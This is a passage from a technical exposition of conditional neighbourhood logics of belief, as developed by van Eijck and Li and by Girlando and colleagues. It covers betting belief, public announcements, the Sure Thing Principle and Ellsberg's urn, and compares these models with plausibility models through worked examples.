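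The rule can also fail when the news is not a surprise. In the race with equal chances, the agent believes that horse 3 will lose. Suppose she learns that it did. Cutting her three two-world neighbourhoods down to {w₁, w₂} gives {w₁, w₂}, {w₁} and {w₂}, so she believes that horse 1 won and also that horse 2 won. No-inconsistency holds this time, but determinacy fails. The correct list contains only {w₁, w₂}, because horses 1 and 2 now each have a chance of ½.

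One could instead keep only the neighbourhoods that already lie inside ⟦φ⟧. This gives the right answer in the race, but in Alice's case no neighbourhood lies inside {v}, so her list would be empty and she would not even believe that v won.

For betting belief, the correct list always lies between these two. The second rule never adds a wrong belief, because if a proposition inside ⟦φ⟧ has a probability above ½, conditioning on φ cannot lower that probability. The first rule never omits a right belief, because if ψ has a probability above ½ given φ, then φ → ψ, which is also true wherever φ is false, already had a probability above ½.

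### What the list leaves out

No rule can always find the correct list between those limits, because a plain neighbourhood list does not contain enough information. Van Eijck shows this with the disease that affects one person in 100. After a positive test, only two of the four worlds remain:

| World | Weight before the test | Probability after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| w: disease, positive | 0.009 | 1/23 |
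| v: disease, negative | 0.001 | deleted |
| u: no disease, positive | 0.198 | 22/23 |
| s: no disease, negative | 0.792 | deleted |

The two remaining weights add up to 0.207, so the probability that the patient is ill is now 0.009/0.207 = 1/23, and she should still believe that she is healthy. But before the test her list contained exactly the sets that include s, so once s is ruled out, the list gives her no reason to favour u over w.

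Swapping w and u throughout the list of neighbourhoods leaves the list unchanged, which is enough for the argument. Van Eijck instead supports it by saying that every neighbourhood containing one of w and u also contains the other, which is not quite right, since {s, u} is a neighbourhood and does not contain w.

Suppose a second patient has the weights for w and u swapped, with 0.198 for w and 0.009 for u. For her, the disease is common and the test rarely errs. She starts with the same list as the first patient, but after a positive test she should believe that she is ill. A rule based only on the list gives the same result for both patients, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

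The same thing can happen with news the agent expected. In the horse race, chances of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 produce the same list as equal chances. If horse 3 then loses, an agent with the unequal chances should believe that horse 1 won (with probability about 0.53), while an agent with equal chances should have no view on which horse won.

### A list for every supposition

Van Eijck's solution is to record in advance what the agent would believe on each supposition. A conditional neighbourhood function assigns a list N(w, X) to each world w and each proposition X. The members of the list are the propositions that she believes at w on the supposition of X. Given a probability measure, betting belief produces the lists

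N(w, X) = {Y ⊆ X ∩ [w] : P(Y) > P((X ∩ [w]) − Y)}

For the first patient, each world outweighs all the lighter ones together, and the order from heaviest to lightest is s, u, w, v. On any supposition she can entertain, she therefore believes whatever is true at the heaviest world compatible with it. If she supposes a positive test, only u and w remain, so she believes whatever is true at u.

Van Eijck and Li define the functions without mentioning probability. Write C for X ∩ [w], the part of the supposition that the agent has not ruled out. There are four conditions:

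- (c) Every member of N(w, X) is a subset of C.
- (ec) If X ∩ [w] = Y ∩ [w], then N(w, X) = N(w, Y).
- (d) If Y ∈ N(w, X), then C − Y ∉ N(w, X).
- (sc) If C − Y ∉ N(w, X) and Y ⊊ Z ⊆ C, then Z ∈ N(w, X).

Condition (ec), "equivalence of conditions", requires that two suppositions lead to the same beliefs if the agent knows they are equivalent. The other conditions are familiar ones with C in place of the whole cell, and (sc) is strong commitment. The earlier proofs carry over, so (d) and (sc) imply monotonicity and no-inconsistency for every supposition. C itself is on the list unless C is empty, in which case the list is empty too.

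The language now has a two-place operator B(φ, ψ), which means that the agent believes ψ on the supposition that φ. Ordinary belief Bψ is B(⊤, ψ).

The axiom for strong commitment needs some care here. Van Eijck and Li's list of axioms states it only for beliefs without a supposition, which places no constraint on the others. Li and van Eijck, in *Public Announcements, Public Lies and Recoveries* (2022), add a supposition χ:

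¬B(χ, ¬φ) ∧ ¬K¬(¬φ ∧ ψ) → B(χ, φ ∨ ψ)

As stated, this is too strong. In the race with equal chances, let χ be "horse 3 loses", φ "horse 1 wins" and ψ "horse 3 wins". Supposing χ, the agent is undecided between horses 1 and 2, so she does not believe ¬φ. For all she knows, ψ is true and φ is false. But she does not believe φ ∨ ψ on the supposition χ, because among the worlds where χ is true, φ ∨ ψ is true only where φ is. The second conjunct should be ¬K¬(χ ∧ ¬φ ∧ ψ), which requires ψ to add a world to φ within χ. Van Eijck and Li's completeness proof uses this corrected form.

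### Alice's lottery repaired

Van Eijck and Li give Alice the following beliefs:

- If X contains t, she believes every subset of X that contains t.
- If X does not contain t, she believes every subset that contains more than half of X.

So if she supposes that her own ticket loses, she treats the other 9,999 tickets alike. These beliefs fit a probability measure, for example one that gives t a weight of 10,000 and every other ticket a weight of 1.

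When someone announces φ, we delete the worlds where φ is false and keep only the lists for suppositions inside ⟦φ⟧, unchanged. Alice then believes what she previously believed on the supposition that φ. When she learns that v won, her list is the one for {v}, which is {{v}}. She now believes and knows that v won.

This kind of update cannot break the conditions, because they already hold for each supposition separately. A plain list could satisfy them before an announcement and violate them afterwards, because it does not specify what the agent would believe if she learned something.

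Conditioning makes the model much larger. A plain neighbourhood function needs one list for each of Alice's cells, but her conditional function needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists per cell, one for each set of tickets. A short formula such as van Eijck and Li's can describe them all, but only because Alice's suppositions follow a pattern.

### Suppositions she knows to be false

As we saw, van Eijck and Li define knowledge in terms of belief. In the new notation, the definition is

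Kφ ↔ ¬B(¬φ, ⊤)

It depends on van Eijck and Li's stipulation that an agent who supposes a known falsehood has no beliefs. In Girlando and colleagues' logic, such an agent believes everything instead, so she knows φ when she believes ⊥ on the supposition that ¬φ. Both choices mark certain suppositions as impossible, but the two logics differ on a few principles. In Girlando and colleagues' logic, an agent always believes what she supposes, whereas in van Eijck and Li's she never believes a contradiction, whatever she supposes. Neither logic can have both principles, because an agent who supposes a contradiction would have to both believe it and not believe it.

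The stipulation does not affect learning from public announcements, because these are always true. They therefore never eliminate the actual world, and an agent can never learn something that she knows to be false. The stipulation does matter for other uses of supposition. For example, a spectator who knows that horse 1 won may still have a view about which horse would have won if horse 1 had not, and neither logic can represent this view.

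Van Eijck and Li suggest a remedy based on Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. When X lies entirely outside the agent's cell, a selection function picks a world u in X, and her beliefs on the supposition of X are those she would have on that supposition at u. They call this a naive way to relax the stipulation. It would violate (c), because the new neighbourhoods lie in [u] instead of [w]. The definition of knowledge would also fail, because she would now believe ⊤ on the supposition of a known falsehood, so K would have to become a separate part of the language again.

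Learning false information requires a different kind of update. Li and van Eijck distinguish what an agent knows from her convictions, which obey KD45 and may be false. They identify her betting beliefs with what she believes on the supposition that her convictions are true. A public lie changes her convictions but deletes no worlds, so her conditional lists stay the same. If she has accepted a lie, announcing the truth does not undo its effect. She first has to hear that there is no evidence for the lie, which makes her reconsider the possibilities it had excluded.

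### Removing announcements from the language

To reason about announcements, van Eijck and Li add sentences of the form [φ]ψ, which means that if φ is true, ψ is true after someone announces φ. Every such sentence is equivalent to one without announcements. The axiom that removes them from beliefs is

[φ]B(ψ, χ) ↔ (φ → B(φ ∧ [φ]ψ, [φ]χ))

The left side is about what the agent believes after the announcement, and the right side is about what she believed before it. For sentences ψ and χ that do not mention knowledge or belief, an announcement cannot change their truth value at a world, so the axiom says simply that she believes χ on the supposition ψ after the announcement if she believed χ on the supposition φ ∧ ψ beforehand. For plain belief this becomes

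[φ]Bχ ↔ (φ → B(φ, χ))

The extra announcement operators are needed when ψ or χ is about belief, because learning φ can change whether that formula is true. For example, let p be "horse 1 won" and let φ be the Moore sentence "horse 1 won, but the agent does not believe it".

1. By the axiom, [φ]Bp is equivalent to φ → B(φ, [φ]p).
2. An announcement does not change who won, so [φ]p is equivalent to φ → p. This is a logical truth, because p is part of φ.
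3. If φ is true, the agent has not ruled it out, so she believes every logical truth on the supposition that φ.
4. So [φ]Bp is always true. After the announcement she believes that horse 1 won, which makes φ false.

Further axioms handle basic sentences, negations and conjunctions. Applying the axioms repeatedly, starting with the innermost announcement, removes every announcement from a sentence. Adding them to a complete calculus for conditional belief therefore gives a complete calculus for the language with announcements.

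No such axiom exists for a language with only K and plain B. Every sentence of that language has the same truth value for the two patients whose weights for w and u are swapped, but after a positive test one believes she is ill and the other does not.

Van Eijck and Li also treat announcements of whether φ is true. Such an announcement splits each cell in two, with the φ-worlds on one side and the rest on the other, and deletes no worlds. This suits the first patient before she opens the envelope with her result. She will believe that she is healthy whatever the result, and even more firmly if it is negative. She is therefore in a position to know that the test will not change her betting belief. But a positive result would still raise the probability of disease from 1/100 to 1/23. Betting belief is too coarse to explain why this is enough, in van Eijck's telling, for her to agree to further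 tests.

### The Sure Thing Principle

The patient's reasoning is an instance of a principle that Leonard Savage illustrated with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win. Savage concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Van Eijck and Li restate this Sure Thing Principle for belief:

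B(φ, ψ) ∧ B(¬φ, ψ) → Bψ

Every probability measure satisfies this condition. If ψ outweighs ¬ψ among the φ-worlds and also among the ¬φ-worlds, then it outweighs ¬ψ overall, because the weights add.

Conditional neighbourhood models can violate it. Van Eijck and Li's example is the urn with 30 red balls, 30 green balls and 60 that are yellow or blue, which they adapt from Daniel Ellsberg's work on ambiguity. Alice dislikes unknown odds. If the choice is between red and yellow she bets on red, and if it is between green and blue she bets on green. Her lists include:

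| Supposition | What she believes |
|---|---|
| red or yellow | {red}, {red, yellow} |
| green or blue | {green}, {green, blue} |
| none | every set of three or four colours |

On either of the first two suppositions, she believes that the ball will be red or green. One of the suppositions must be true, so by the Sure Thing Principle she should believe outright that the ball will be red or green. But she does not believe this, because it covers only two colours.

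Van Eijck and Li write that she even believes the ball will be yellow or blue. That is a slip, because "yellow or blue" also covers only two colours. The counterexample still works, because it requires only that she does not believe "red or green".

Such a model exists, because the lists in the table satisfy (d) and (sc), and for every other supposition we can let her believe whatever covers more than half of its colours. Van Eijck and Li explain that the example works because none of the conditions connects her lists for different suppositions unless she knows those suppositions to be equivalent.

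They present this freedom as an advantage, since it makes room for people who are averse to ambiguity. Alice's attitude is certainly common, but one can doubt that it is a matter of belief. She may prefer to bet on red because she knows the odds, without thinking red more likely than yellow. If she really regards the bets as favourable, she can also lose money for certain. Suppose she makes three bets:

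- She pays $1.01 to collect $2 if the ball is red, with her money back if it is neither red nor yellow.
- She pays $1.01 to collect $2 if the ball is green, with her money back if it is neither green nor blue.
- She pays $1 to collect $2 if the ball is yellow or blue, which she knows to be a fair bet.

Exactly one of the first two bets goes ahead, so she pays $2.01 in total. She collects $2 whatever the colour, either from that bet or from the third.

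The conditions also allow agents who have no such excuse. Suppose an agent believes outright that horse 2 will win and that horse 3 will lose, but on the supposition that horse 3 loses, she believes that horse 1 will win. Both lists satisfy (d) and (sc), so the model allows these beliefs, although it is hard to see what could make them reasonable. She also violates the Sure Thing Principle, because she would believe that horse 2 had lost whether horse 3 lost or won, yet she now believes that horse 2 will win.

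There are many such agents. A single cell of three worlds has 189 conditional neighbourhood functions, because there are seven possible lists for the whole cell, three for each of the three pairs, and one for each single world and for ∅. Only 31 of these functions come from a probability measure. In a cell this small, every plain list that satisfies (d) and (sc) has a suitable measure.

Van Eijck and Li recover probability by way of comparisons. An agent considers α more likely than β if, on the supposition that exactly one of them is true, she believes α:

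α ≻ β means B(α ↔ ¬β, α)

The idea resembles John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. One tosses the coin twice, starts again if the results match, and otherwise uses the first result. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads are equally likely, because the worlds where both tosses land heads, or neither does, don't affect the comparison.

In a conditional neighbourhood model these comparisons can form a cycle, with horse 1 more likely to win than horse 2, horse 2 more likely than horse 3, and horse 3 more likely than horse 1. Adding an infinite series of axioms similar to Scott's rules out such cycles, and van Eijck and Li show that the resulting logic is complete for models with weights.

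### Belief ranked by plausibility

Girlando and colleagues use neighbourhoods differently to model conditional belief. They start from a logic by Oliver Board, Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, in which each agent ranks worlds by plausibility. An agent believes ψ on the supposition that φ when ψ is true at all the most plausible φ-worlds in her cell.

Girlando and colleagues replace the plausibility ranking with nested neighbourhoods, like the spheres in David Lewis's semantics for counterfactuals. For any two neighbourhoods of a world, one contains the other. The smallest holds the most plausible worlds, and each larger one adds less plausible worlds. An agent believes ψ on the supposition φ if some neighbourhood contains a φ-world and φ → ψ is true at every world in it. If no neighbourhood contains a φ-world, she believes everything on that supposition. Girlando and colleagues prove that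 this semantics makes the same sentences valid as the ranking does, and they use it to build a proof system that can decide whether any given sentence is valid.

For the first patient, the neighbourhoods would be {s}, {s, u}, {s, u, w} and the whole cell. The smallest one that contains a positive test is {s, u}. The only world in it with a positive test is u, so on that supposition she believes that she is healthy, as probability also requires. The two approaches agree here because each world outweighs all the less probable ones together. In general they differ:

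| Principle | Conditional neighbourhoods | Betting belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure Thing Principle | can fail | holds | holds |
| Strong commitment | holds | holds | can fail |
| Closure under conjunction | can fail | can fail | holds |
| Learning what she already believes never costs her a belief | can fail | can fail | holds |

Strong commitment fails for an agent who finds all three horses equally plausible. She believes only that one of them will win, and we saw that strong commitment excludes this list. So the logic of plausibility is neither stronger nor weaker than van Eijck and Li's.

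The Sure Thing Principle holds for plausibility because of a more general axiom in Girlando and colleagues' system:

B(φ, χ) ∧ B(ψ, χ) → B(φ ∨ ψ, χ)

The Sure Thing Principle is the case where ψ is ¬φ. When φ and ψ can both be true, the axiom fails for betting belief. Let the chances of horses 1, 2 and 3 winning be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2. Supposing that horse 3 loses, the agent believes that horse 1 will win, because its probability is then 3/5. The same holds supposing that horse 2 loses. At least one of these suppositions must be true, but without either of them, she does not believe that horse 1 will win, because its probability is only 3/7. On a plausibility ranking, a world that beats each of its rivals separately also beats them together, but probabilities add up, so two less likely horses can together be more likely to win than the favourite.

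The last row of the table reflects a principle of minimal change from the theory of belief revision. In Girlando and colleagues' logic, if an agent already believes φ, she has the same beliefs on the supposition that φ as she has without it. They also have an axiom for news that she does not believe to be false. In the case without any prior supposition, it is

¬B¬φ → (B(φ, ψ) ↔ B(φ → ψ))

This is the rule of cutting neighbourhoods down, limited to news that does not contradict her beliefs. The rule failed for betting belief, but with this limit it is correct for plausibility.

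The race with equal chances shows why the agent with betting beliefs cannot follow it. She believes that horse 3 will lose and that horse 1 will lose. Learning that horse 3 did lose makes it more likely that horse 1 won, so the probability that horse 1 lost falls from ⅔ to ½. She therefore gives up her belief about horse 1, even though she was right about horse 3.
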